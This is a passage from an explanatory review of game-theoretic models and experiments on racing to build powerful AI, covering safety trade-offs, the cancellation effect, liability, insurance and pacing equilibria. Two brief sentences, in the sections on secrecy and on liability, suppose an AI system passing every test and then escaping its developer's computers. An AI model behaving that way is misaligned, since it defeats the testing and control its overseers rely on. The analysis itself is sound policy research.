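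If each developer also counted harm to those people, holding could become the better choice whatever the rival did. At h = 10 percent, this would happen if the harm were worth more than 80, or eight times what a developer earns when both hold. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) likewise argues that firms in its model would find it easier to hold back if they counted social losses. Counting the harm matters because a developer that holds makes disaster less likely. If the rival's system alone were certain to cause any disaster that was coming, counting the harm would give a developer no reason to hold.

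### How much safety a team gives up

Real developers also choose how careful to be. Armstrong and colleagues model this choice for any number of teams, n. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the losers' precautions.

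Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster. In the two-developer example, a developer that holds while its rival builds gets 3 and the rival gets 20, which corresponds to an enmity of 0.85.

The maximum μ describes how much skill matters compared with taking risks. A team that drops all its precautions can make up the whole gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams if μ is 1, but only a tenth of it if μ is 10.

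In the first case, no team knows how capable any team is, itself included. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the real situation, because organisations know their resources but not how hard AI is to build. Since nothing the teams know distinguishes them, they all choose the same s. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Each win it takes from a rival is worth s times e, because the outcome would have been safe with probability s in either case. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that number is above 1, the teams choose total safety.

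Safety therefore falls as enmity between teams rises and as more teams join the race. More teams make each one less careful because a team suffers from its own risk-taking only if it wins, and with many competitors it seldom expects to win.

Next, suppose each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Each team then chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Stronger teams take more care, and the strongest still wins.

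If all teams know each other's capabilities, the result depends on Δ, the gap in capability between the top two. The second team can overtake the leader only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. The leader prevents this by lowering its safety to Δ/e, the point at which overtaking would no longer be worth the extra risk to the second team. If the two are equally capable, Δ is zero and the winner takes no precautions.

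The table gives the chance of disaster that these formulas produce when μ is 1.

| | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The risk is lowest in every row when teams know no one's capability, not even their own, a result Armstrong and colleagues present as surprising. A team that doesn't know its own capability can't react to being weak, and one that doesn't know its rivals' capabilities can't react to a rival close behind. At an enmity of 0.5, knowing every team's capability is safer than knowing only one's own, but the reverse is true when skill matters enough.

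Although extra teams generally make the race more dangerous, they can make it safer if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. At μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. In this case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

The teams gain little from taking these risks. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and adds a formula for each team's expected payoff. With two teams, an enmity of 1, all capabilities known and μ = 1, average safety is one third, so each team expects one sixth of the value of winning safely. If both took full precautions, each would expect half of that value. Cutting safety doesn't change which team wins, because both teams cut it and the more capable one stays ahead.

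By the formula Δ/e, close races look especially dangerous, and the lead among frontier developers has typically changed hands every few weeks. But frontier developers can choose their level of safety again with every model, whereas the teams in this theory choose only once, which is why Fudenberg and Koh describe it as a static game.

A more serious limit for the larger argument is that a team in the model can always make its AI completely safe by accepting a lower score, so all the danger comes from teams choosing not to. The model can therefore explain why developers might neglect a safety method that works, but not what happens if nobody has such a method. In that case, even a single careful team with no competitors could cause the disaster.

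### Many firms with few resources each

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a new team brings its own abilities to the race. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead hold the industry's total resources fixed and divide them among more firms. Each firm splits its share between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom but slows the firm down. As the number of firms grows, more of the industry's resources go to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and its arrival is more likely to end in doom. Gan likewise finds that additional labs make each lab race harder.

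The two-developer example helps show why. Suppose one owner controlled both developers and received both payoffs. At h = 10 percent, it would expect 20 from building nothing, 20.7 from building one system and 19.44 from building two, so it would build one. Above 13 percent it would build none, whereas two independent developers would both keep building until h reached at least 50 percent. The single owner stops at a lower h because it gains nothing by taking customers from itself and bears the full loss if either system causes a disaster.

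Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though they can expect to lose from achieving it. In an account published by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well compete and hope to win.

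The same cutoff determines whether giving every firm more resources makes doom more or less likely. AGI always arrives sooner, but the chance that it ends in doom falls when there are few firms, because they also spend more on safety, and rises when there are many. A limit on compute could therefore increase the danger in an industry with few firms and reduce it in one with many. It is hard to say which case describes today's frontier developers, because the answer depends on how large the prize and the danger are, and estimates of both differ widely.

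Some of these findings are more hopeful. If one firm can convincingly commit to a slower, safer approach, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A government project that puts safety first can have a similar effect on private rivals. The model may also explain why an executive might call for regulation while spending billions on development. A firm can want a common rule for selfish reasons and still race until it gets one.

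### When a larger disaster fails to deter

In the two-developer example, disasters at the top of the range are large enough to frighten competitors into stopping. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this does not hold for AGI. He studies two states, with the United States and China in mind, at the point when one of them could deploy an AGI system.

Let V be the value of a working AGI and I the cost of deploying it. The system is aligned with probability q. If it is, the state that deployed it (the leader) keeps a share 1 − S of the value, and the other state (the follower) gets the share S. If it is not aligned, both suffer a loss D. The expected payoffs are:

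Leader: (1 − S)qV − (1 − q)D − I

Follower: SqV − (1 − q)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − q)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. The state prefers to lead whenever V is greater than I/((1 − 2S)q), a threshold that does not depend on D. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

In an invented example, V is 60, I is 10 and q is 50 percent, the follower gains nothing, and each state loses 100 in a disaster. The leader then expects to lose 30 and the follower 50, so leading is better by 20. If each state would lose 1,000 in a disaster instead, the leader expects to lose 480 and the follower 500. Both are far worse off, but leading is still better by 20, so each state has as much reason to go first as before.

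Without a rival, a state in these conditions would not deploy until its expected payoff was positive, which requires V to be above 120 when the loss from a disaster is 100. Competition lowers this threshold to 20. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region" because states within it deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. A larger disaster raises only the upper threshold, so the region grows. With a loss of 1,000, it extends from 20 to 1,020.

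Under nuclear deterrence, a country that doesn't launch a first strike normally avoids the war, so a more destructive war makes striking first less attractive. In Tan's model, the follower can't avoid the danger by holding back.

The region also grows if each state thinks itself the more careful one. The cost of disaster, D, then no longer cancels out. The benefit of going first rises by D multiplied by the difference between the two chances of alignment, an amount Tan calls the saviour premium. Suppose a state in the example gives itself a 50 percent chance of alignment and its rival 40 percent. If D is 100, the premium is 10, enough to cover the whole cost of deployment. The state would go first even if a working AGI were worth nothing to it. In this case, the more a state fears disaster, the faster the race. A state that thought its rival more careful would instead have a reason to let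 the rival go first.

### Tan's remedies

One of his remedies is liability. A regulator would require a developer to deposit a large sum before deploying a system, and the developer would forfeit the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. The developer has to pay in advance because nobody could collect after an existential disaster. The deposit appears only in the leader's payoff, so it does not cancel out.

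Tan compares the resulting threshold with the choice of a planner who cares about both states equally and so counts the disaster twice. To make the leader wait as long as the planner would, the liability must equal 2D, which is 200 in the example and delays deployment until V reaches 220. In the equation, the leader pays only if its system turns out to be misaligned, but under the proposal it loses the deposit for any uncertified deployment. Because that loss is certain, the deposit can be smaller than the liability, and 100 would be enough in the example.

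If the disaster were global, no company or government could deposit either amount. Tan acknowledges this about his own figure but argues that a smaller deposit still helps, since any increase raises the threshold. He also concedes that a state might willingly forfeit the money if winning gave it lasting dominance.

His second remedy therefore reduces the prize for winning. Under a windfall clause, the parties promise in advance to share the profits from very powerful AI. The follower must receive a share of (1 − q)D/(I + 2(1 − q)D) for the leader to wait as long as the planner would. That share is 45 percent in the example and 49.5 percent if the damage from a disaster, D, is 1,000. It approaches half as the technology becomes more dangerous.

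Both remedies depend on institutions that the race makes hard to build. The winner would have to honour its promise after gaining what Tan calls dominance in every domain. A regulator that could take huge deposits from rival states could probably also impose a common limit on their speed.

### The assumptions behind the result

Tan's result depends most on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. He compares deploying with holding back while the rival deploys at the same moment, with the same chance of alignment, q. This leaves out the case in which both wait. In his model, waiting makes AGI safer because more research time raises q, with diminishing returns. If one year of research brings q to 50 percent, his formula gives 90 percent after about three years and four months. With V still at 60 and D at 100, the leader would then expect to gain 34 and the follower to lose only 10.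 Both outcomes are better than the loss of 30 that a leader expects from deploying now. A state would reject this delay only if it believed that its rival wouldn't wait.

Changing one detail of the two-developer example has much the same effect. Suppose a second builder adds no danger, because any disaster comes from whichever system is first. If its rival builds, a developer now expects 12(1 − h) from building and 3(1 − h) from holding, so building is better however large h is. If its rival holds, it still expects 20(1 − h) from building and 10 from holding. When h is above 50 percent, neither developer gains by building alone, so both holding remains a possible outcome. The cancellation effect explains why a race is hard to stop once it has started, but it does not show that a race is inevitable.

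Tan treats the rival's acceleration as "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". He contrasts this with *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), in which Abraham, Kavner and Moon model the choice before a race begins. As he reports it, their prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game with stable mutual restraint once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan's model, unlike theirs, gives the same result however large the disaster is. Which model is more realistic depends on whether a developer can still influence what its rival does.

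Tan allows for the effects of verification. If a state could confirm that its rival was years from being able to deploy, it could ignore the threat and wait until deployment was worthwhile in itself. Near the end of the race, however, information about a rival's progress could provoke a lagging state into deploying an unsafe system before it lost. Armstrong and colleagues find that information makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model can use it only to adjust their safety levels, not to check that everyone is keeping an agreement.

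The second major assumption is that coming second is worth almost nothing. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether winning would let a country dominate the losers completely. The commercial record so far also gives the assumption little support, since developers that lost first place have kept growing. But that record comes from ordinary AI models, and Tan's claim is about a system that, unlike them, would confer military supremacy and improve itself without help.

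Even a fairly generous second prize would not reverse his result. If the follower in the example received 30 percent of the value, the threshold for deployment would rise from 20 to 50, but the leader would still deploy at V = 60 and still expect a net loss from doing so. Doubts about total domination weaken the incentive to go first, but they don't remove it unless second place is worth nearly as much as first or the rival can be persuaded to wait.

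Katzke and Futerman accept two assumptions used to argue for racing, that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. They conclude from these assumptions that a race would increase the risks of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI and of undermining liberal democracy. If both governments understood this, each would have reason to prefer joint control and would know that the other did too.

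Tan also concludes that "warning shots", serious accidents that stop short of catastrophe, would not slow the race. An accident might convince both states that D is larger than they had thought, but D has no effect on when they deploy. But an accident could also lower their estimates of q, the chance of alignment, which does affect when they deploy because the leader wins the prize only if its system is aligned. If both states' estimates fell from 50 to 10 percent, the threshold in the example would rise from 20 to 100, and they would not deploy a system worth 60. Even in this model, an accident could therefore delay deployment if it showed developers how little control they had.

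## Models in which rivals hold back

In Tan's model, states choose once, and the game ends as soon as one of them deploys. A real developer can slow down, watch how its rivals respond and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh allow for this in a model of two firms and reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that a high enough risk of disaster makes self-interested rivals hold back.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

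At each moment, each firm picks a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past progress, so a pause leaves it unchanged. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g that neither firm can change. Because g is below 1, the capability of a firm that keeps racing eventually exceeds the threshold.

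Neither firm is in danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it passes the threshold, both firms face a hazard, the chance per unit of time that a disaster occurs if none has occurred yet. The hazard grows as that firm's capability rises further above the threshold. Pausing above the threshold does not remove the danger, which lasts until safety catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

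Until then, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at the rate

profit = e^(αA − βB)

Here α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress and β how much it loses from its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Each maximizes its expected profit over all future time,

value = ∫ e^(−rt) × S(t) × e^(αA − βB) dt

where r is the rate at which it discounts the future and S(t) is the chance that no disaster has happened by time t.

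As an invented example, suppose α is 0.3 and β is 0.2 per year of racing. A firm that races for a year raises its own profit by 35 percent and cuts its rival's by 18 percent. If both race, each earns about 10.5 percent more. Suppose also that safety advances at half the speed of racing, so g is 0.5, and that the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold.

### When firms race and when they pace

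Suppose the firms are level and at the threshold. If both pace, moving only as fast as safety does, their profits grow at 5 percent a year without risk. If both race, their profits grow at 10 percent a year, but they face the hazard. Racing together is therefore worth more to both when the hazard is below 5 percent a year, or in general below (1 − g)(α − β).

Suppose one firm has a small lead over a rival that will race regardless. If the leader slows to the speed of safety, it avoids the hazard for as long as it stays ahead. It gives up 15 percentage points of growth, because all of the lost progress is its own and the rival's progress hurts it just as much either way. Slowing unilaterally is therefore worthwhile only when the hazard exceeds 15 percent a year, or (1 − g)α in general.

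These two cutoffs produce three regions. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by departing alone.

- Below 5 percent a year, the firms race, and permanent pacing is not an equilibrium.
- From 5 to 15 percent, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above 15 percent, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not.

If the hazard varies with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give a race from the threshold the same value.

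The middle region is (1 − g)β wide. If a rival's progress did no harm, β would be zero, the region would disappear, and firms would race only when both preferred to. So in this model, the rivalry incentive explains the races that both firms would rather avoid, and the reward incentive explains the races at low hazards, which both firms want even though outsiders share the danger.

A firm in the middle region cannot bring about pacing by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader waits at the threshold until its rival catches up, but the rival keeps racing, so the leader has to race again without its lead. It ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had never slowed. Pacing works when each firm expects the other to stop at the threshold too. The firms can support that expectation by threatening to race forever if either one ever stops pacing.

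Pacing also requires that safety not be too far behind. In the invented example, with a hazard of 10 percent and a discount rate of 12 percent, level firms above the threshold will pause if safety needs less than about 4.3 years to catch up. If it needs longer, they keep racing, because waiting would mean giving up too much growth while remaining in danger. Firms that would have paced from the threshold may therefore refuse to return to it once they have gone far past it.

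### Safety progress, patience and secrecy

When safety research is faster, a firm gives up less by pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, a firm that paces moves at nearly full speed, so the cutoffs fall from 5 and 15 percent to 2 and 6 percent. Faster safety research also makes racing less dangerous, which weakens the incentive to pace, but Fudenberg and Koh prove that the first effect is at least as strong under their assumptions about the hazard. Racing can still be an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms.

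Patience makes pacing more likely because the worst danger in a long race comes late, after the leader has moved far above the threshold. A firm that discounts the future heavily gives that danger little weight. If the hazard is constant, the danger is not delayed, and patience does not affect the cutoffs.

Secrecy weakens pacing. Developers normally have more capable models in-house than they have released, and Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. During the lag, a firm can race unobserved and build a lead that its rival can't erase afterwards. Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can survive any lag if the hazard is above the upper one. Between the cutoffs, it survives only up to a maximum lag, which in the example is 7.7 years at a hazard of 10 percent but 17 months at 6 percent.

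As a remedy, they suggest letting outsiders observe internal progress, for instance through an evaluator who works inside the company. They mention METR, which evaluates frontier models. This part of the model treats unreleased systems as harmless. If a system could escape from the developer's computers, that assumption is doubtful, and secrecy would hide the danger as well as the developer's lead.

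### Why danger deters in one model and not in another

Fudenberg and Koh disagree with Tan partly because they use "high risk" differently. Fudenberg and Koh raise the probability of disaster, whereas Tan's main result concerns the size of the disaster, with its probability held fixed. A higher probability of failure delays deployment in Tan's model too. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no separate number for the size of a disaster, because a firm's loss is always its future profit.

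The remaining disagreement comes from what each model allows the players to do. The comparison below adds Abraham and colleagues' model of two countries deciding how fast to develop AGI.

| | Tan | Fudenberg and Koh | Abraham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacting to a rival | None: the rival will deploy anyway | Each firm sees the other's progress and can respond | None: both choose once, at the same time |
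| Pausing and resuming | Impossible, since deployment ends the game | Possible at any time | No pause: countries choose normal or accelerated development |
| Second place | Worth almost nothing | Continued profit and a chance to catch up | Some gain from adopting the winner's AGI |
| Effect of more danger | A larger loss does not delay deployment | A higher hazard first permits pacing, then rules out constant racing | Mutual restraint becomes more stable |

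The results depend mostly on the assumption about how rivals react. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the more capable firm. A firm that is level with a rival that will keep racing regardless therefore can't make anyone safer by slowing down, which is Tan's cancellation effect. For this reason, in their version with hidden capabilities, it remains an equilibrium for both firms to race however high the hazard. Slowing down helps if it leads the rival to slow down too.

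When rivals can react to each other, the shared danger encourages restraint. A disaster would end the rival's profits too, so a firm that pauses has some reason to expect caution in return. Fudenberg and Koh use this to calculate an upper limit on the chance of disaster by any given date. The limit applies only if the firms start even at the threshold, safety advances at more than half the racing speed, and the discount rate exceeds α.

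Second place also matters because a follower that keeps earning money can catch up, and a leader that slows down can recover later. Neither would be possible if a system gave its owner permanent control. Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions therefore fit today's competition among frontier developers better, while Tan's fit a final step that settles the contest, if there is one.

Abraham and colleagues show that restraint can be stable even if countries cannot respond to each other's choices. They assume that exactly one of two countries will build AGI, and that accelerating takes resources away from risk mitigation and so produces a more dangerous system. If the countries believe the harm from that danger outweighs the advantage of being first, restraint is stable, but so is acceleration. A country that holds back protects itself, because any system it builds will be safer. In Tan's comparison,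 the chance of alignment is the same whichever state deploys, so holding back brings no such benefit.

Other models of competition between states also allow for restraint. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that cumulative existential and systemic risks could create conditions for cooperation in a race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can race or pause, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium on superintelligence. Their choice depends on the gap in capability, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control and uncertainty about the technology.

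In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms can see the safety threshold. Real developers can't, like the climbers in Yudkowsky and Soares's ladder analogy, who don't know which rung is fatal. If two developers disagree about how capable a system can safely be, one may believe it is pacing while its rival thinks it is racing, and neither can be sure when to carry out its threat.

### How much the contest adds

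Gan tries to measure how much faster rivals go than they would under a common rule. His model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers divide their compute among customers, safety research and capability research. Safety research gets 5 percent, and each developer chooses one capability-research share for the whole period. Compute doubles every six months whatever they choose.

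A catastrophe caused by any of the three developers destroys what all of them stood to gain. Without a catastrophe, they keep a basic value and one of them wins a commercial prize. Arriving a year earlier multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. A developer a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other would win 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three were level.

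The table gives the results for several arrangements. The common rule is the single research share that maximizes the developers' total expected payoff.

| Arrangement | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Each developer counts all the hazard it adds, contest remains | 3.1% | – | 33% |
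| No contest, separate choices | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

If the common rule also required 25 percent of compute for safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1 percent.

The gap arises from how much a month of delay must lower the cumulative hazard before a developer accepts it. Under the common rule, the reduction must be at least 0.25 percent, the monthly discount rate. A developer choosing alone counts only a third of the hazard it adds, so it requires three times as much, 0.75 percent. The contest raises this threshold by another 7.5 percentage points, so a racing developer refuses any delay that lowers the hazard by less than about 8.3 percent a month.

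Gan calculates the contest's share of the total gap in two ways. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction that the common rule achieves. If each developer instead first has to count all the hazard it adds, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The two shares average 65 percent.

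The order matters because the causes multiply each other, so no single percentage can be the true share due to the contest. For example, a developer that ignores two-thirds of the hazard it adds gives every private gain from speed, including the prize, three times as much weight relative to that hazard.

The result also depends on how dangerous the race is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap when it is removed first and 20 percent when it is removed second, an average of 44 percent. If that chance is below about 11.8 percent, developers would put more than half their compute into capability research even without a contest.

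### What the calibration assumes

These figures describe a scenario and are not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and reflect its judgment. Gan assumed that racing developers put half their compute into capability research and adjusted the strength of the contest until they did. The calculation therefore assumes that developers race. If the contest were half as strong, they would put 8 percent of their compute into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 percent. If it were twice as strong, they would put in 95 percent, and the chance would be 81 percent.

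The common rule also makes the generous assumption that compute keeps doubling while capability research almost stops for several years. Over 69 months, compute would grow by a factor of about 2,900. If progress almost stopped, customers and investors might stop funding compute, and the takeoff period would then last even longer. The row with at most a year of delay tests a more modest degree of coordination, and it still has a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

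Gan's model also leaves out the payment on each rung of the ladder, and this omission matters more for the argument about rewards. Its developers are paid only at the end, and the money they earn from customers along the way doesn't affect their choices. The model can separate the effects of the contest from those of the neglected hazard, but it can't show how strongly each generation's revenue pushes a developer towards the next.

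### Restraint by one developer

If one developer lowers its capability research to 0.06 percent, the level set by the common rule, its two rivals lower theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction from applying the limit to all three. This is less encouraging than the finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that one firm's commitment can slow the others. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small change by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what each developer keeps anyway, and by speeding up if it is small.

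In Gan's model, a joint promise to follow the common rule would not hold either, because each developer would gain by speeding up again. The developers choose once for the whole takeoff period, so none of them can respond to a broken promise. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond, and they keep the promise because their rivals threaten to resume racing. The two results are compatible, because a voluntary limit on speed fails if nobody can detect and respond to a violation but may hold if rivals can do both quickly.

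Racing developers would partly offset a requirement to do more safety work by also doing more capability research. If every developer had to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, racing developers would raise the share they spend on capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6 percent. For similar reasons, Gan expects the race to stay as fast as before under the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls and audits but not speed.

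### Publishing the research

In Gan's model, developers would slow to the pace of the common rule, without an imposed limit, if they all published their capability findings immediately. They would all work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead and the contest would disappear. With three developers, extra research by one would bring everyone's arrival forward by a third as much as extra research by all three, and would add a third as much hazard. Each would therefore weigh speed against danger in the same proportion as the common rule does.

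Real publication falls short of this. By Gan's formula, a developer that published its findings four months late would still have 35 percent better odds against each rival. Companies can also keep their best research private, and foreign competitors can read whatever they publish. The developers in Gan's model receive compute whatever they do, but a real company that gave away every advance might struggle to raise money for chips.

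Publishing findings is different from revealing how capable a system is. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowing rivals' capabilities can make the race more dangerous, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model it helps firms hold back, because they can check on each other and respond.

### When delay lowers the risk

Slowing down helps only if developers use the time well. Gan distinguishes state hazard, the danger of having a system of a given capability in use, from step hazard, the danger of training a more capable system whose properties nobody yet knows. State hazard accumulates every month, and step hazard accumulates with each gain in capability. A pause stops step hazard, but state hazard continues to accumulate from existing systems. Safety knowledge reduces both.

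Gan's formula for a pause at the start of the takeoff period extends to later ones, if compute stops growing during the pause and safety research continues. A pause then lowers the total danger when

h < σH

where h is the state hazard per month when the pause begins, H is the cumulative hazard that would still lie ahead without a pause, and σ is the monthly rate at which safety research reduces danger. The length of the pause affects how much it helps or harms, but not which of the two it does.

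In Gan's baseline, σ is 0.086, so a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by almost two-thirds. At the start of the takeoff period, h is only about 0.0024 and H is 1.39, which corresponds to the 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The right-hand side is about 50 times the left. A year's pause lowers the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent.

In the same equations, h is near 0.6 by the end of a full-speed takeoff. A one-month pause at that point would carry a chance of catastrophe of more than 40 percent, and there would be almost no later danger left for it to reduce. A pause starts to do more harm than good after roughly 16 of the 18 months. Capability and danger both grow very fast at the end, and three-quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months. A government that waited for clear evidence of danger might therefore order a pause when it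 had become harmful, unless it also took the most capable systems out of use.

The benefit of delay also depends on how long the takeoff lasts. At the racing pace in an 18-month takeoff, the knowledge gained from a month of delay lowers the hazard by 10.8 percent, while the longer exposure raises it by 2.6 percent. In a nine-month takeoff with the same total danger, the knowledge lowers the hazard by about as much, but the exposure raises it by 6.4 percent.

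If safety research achieved nothing, σ would be zero and any pause would add to the danger. Gan chose a value for σ, rather than measuring it, so that a year's pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. He took the 40 percent from the AI Futures Project's judgment about a regulated industry. His results therefore assume that delay helps. Whether it would help in practice depends on how much researchers can learn about more capable systems from existing ones.

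### Liability and insurance

A developer would take more account of the hazard it creates if it had to pay for the harm. A company worth $1 trillion can pay a $10 billion claim for an ordinary accident in full, so it has reason to prevent the accident. But the same company could cover only about 0.03 percent of the $3.4 quadrillion loss from the deaths of all Americans. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when its possible liabilities exceed its assets, because the threat of owing more than it has gives it no further reason to be careful.

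Tan accepts that liability works best for disasters that society would survive, such as widespread economic disruption or the failure of critical infrastructure. He argues that it would also deter worse ones, because a developer can't know beforehand whether a misaligned system would cause a survivable disaster or a fatal one. A penalty for deploying without a safety certificate therefore gives the developer a reason to prevent both. This argument is plausible if the same fault causes both and a certifier can find it. It is much less plausible if a system behaves well in every test and causes no small accidents before it can escape.

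Insurers could impose some of the discipline that courts don't. They can charge a careless developer more, inspect its work or refuse to cover it. But an insured developer has less reason to be careful because someone else pays, a problem known as moral hazard. Trout (2025) concludes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect. He sees little potential for insurance to reduce harm from small accidents involving a company's own products, where the market already helps to punish carelessness, and more potential for it to reduce harm from catastrophes that affect outsiders.

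Insurance policies typically exclude catastrophic risks, however, and Trout doubts that the market will change this on its own. He proposes that governments require cover for catastrophes, preferably from a single specialized insurer that the major developers own together. A developer could not meet the requirement by insuring through its own subsidiary. Critics of the approach point out that competing insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, a problem that a single insurer would avoid. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the subject, but he says it did not fund the research.

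Even a compulsory scheme would have a limit, because an insurer's assets are finite too. An insurer with enough capital could charge developers for the risk of a disaster that cost hundreds of billions of dollars. But it would have no financial reason to distinguish a disaster that bankrupted it from one that killed everyone, since it would lose the same amount in both.

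## Experiments with people in simulated races

The players in these models calculate what each choice is worth and pick the best one, but real people may misjudge the odds, copy a rival or want to win for its own sake. Researchers have therefore put volunteers into simulated races with set rewards and dangers, and recorded what they chose.

### A race with a risk for the winner

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and had each run a company in a technology race. Before collecting data, they registered their main predictions that people would choose more safely when the danger to themselves was greater, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction.

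The game simplifies the kind of contest that Armstrong and colleagues model. In each round, both players choose at the same time between Safe, which moves them one step forward, and Unsafe, which moves them one and a half steps. Each choice also earns a small immediate payment, in units worth 2 pence.

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
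| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, which gives an average of nine rounds. When the race ended, the player who had gone further won 100 units, or £2, and tied players split the prize.

Each Unsafe choice raised a player's risk of a setback. The final risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a player who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds faced a 40 percent risk. A setback wiped out everything the player had earned in the race, but only players who won or tied could have one.

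By the researchers' formulas, players who made the same choice in every round could expect these total earnings:

| Player's choice / rival's choice | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe / Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe / Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe / Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe / Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, always choosing Unsafe is better than always choosing Safe, whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 percent, a player limited to these two strategies does best by copying the rival, as in the middle range of the two-developer example. But players could mix their choices. Against a rival who always chose Safe, one Unsafe move was enough to win by half a step, and in a nine-round race that move carried a risk of only 10 percent even when the maximum risk was 90 percent. Some Unsafe play therefore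 made sense in every group.

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Everyone who finished received £2 plus earnings of up to £5. Of the 131 who did not finish, most ran out of time and 27 failed a test on the rules. The main analysis covers 338 participants and the 2,888 decisions they made from the second round on. Their average age was 28, and 44 percent were South African.

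Participants chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time both when the maximum risk was 60 percent and when it was 90 percent. The researchers had registered this comparison in advance. They later added a group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, who chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The increase is barely significant by the usual test, and is not significant in a regression that allows for participants' backgrounds and for the links between paired players. The groups also took part months apart, and South Africans made up 69 percent of the added group but only 23 percent of the group with a 60 percent maximum risk, so the difference may have nothing to do with risk.

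To measure their attitudes to risk, participants were asked before the race to pick one of six coin-flip gambles. The options ranged from a certain 28 units to an equal chance of 2 or 70. People who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race.

### What went with unsafe choices

After these null results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. Such exploratory findings need to be confirmed in a new experiment, because anyone who checks enough possible patterns will find some by chance.

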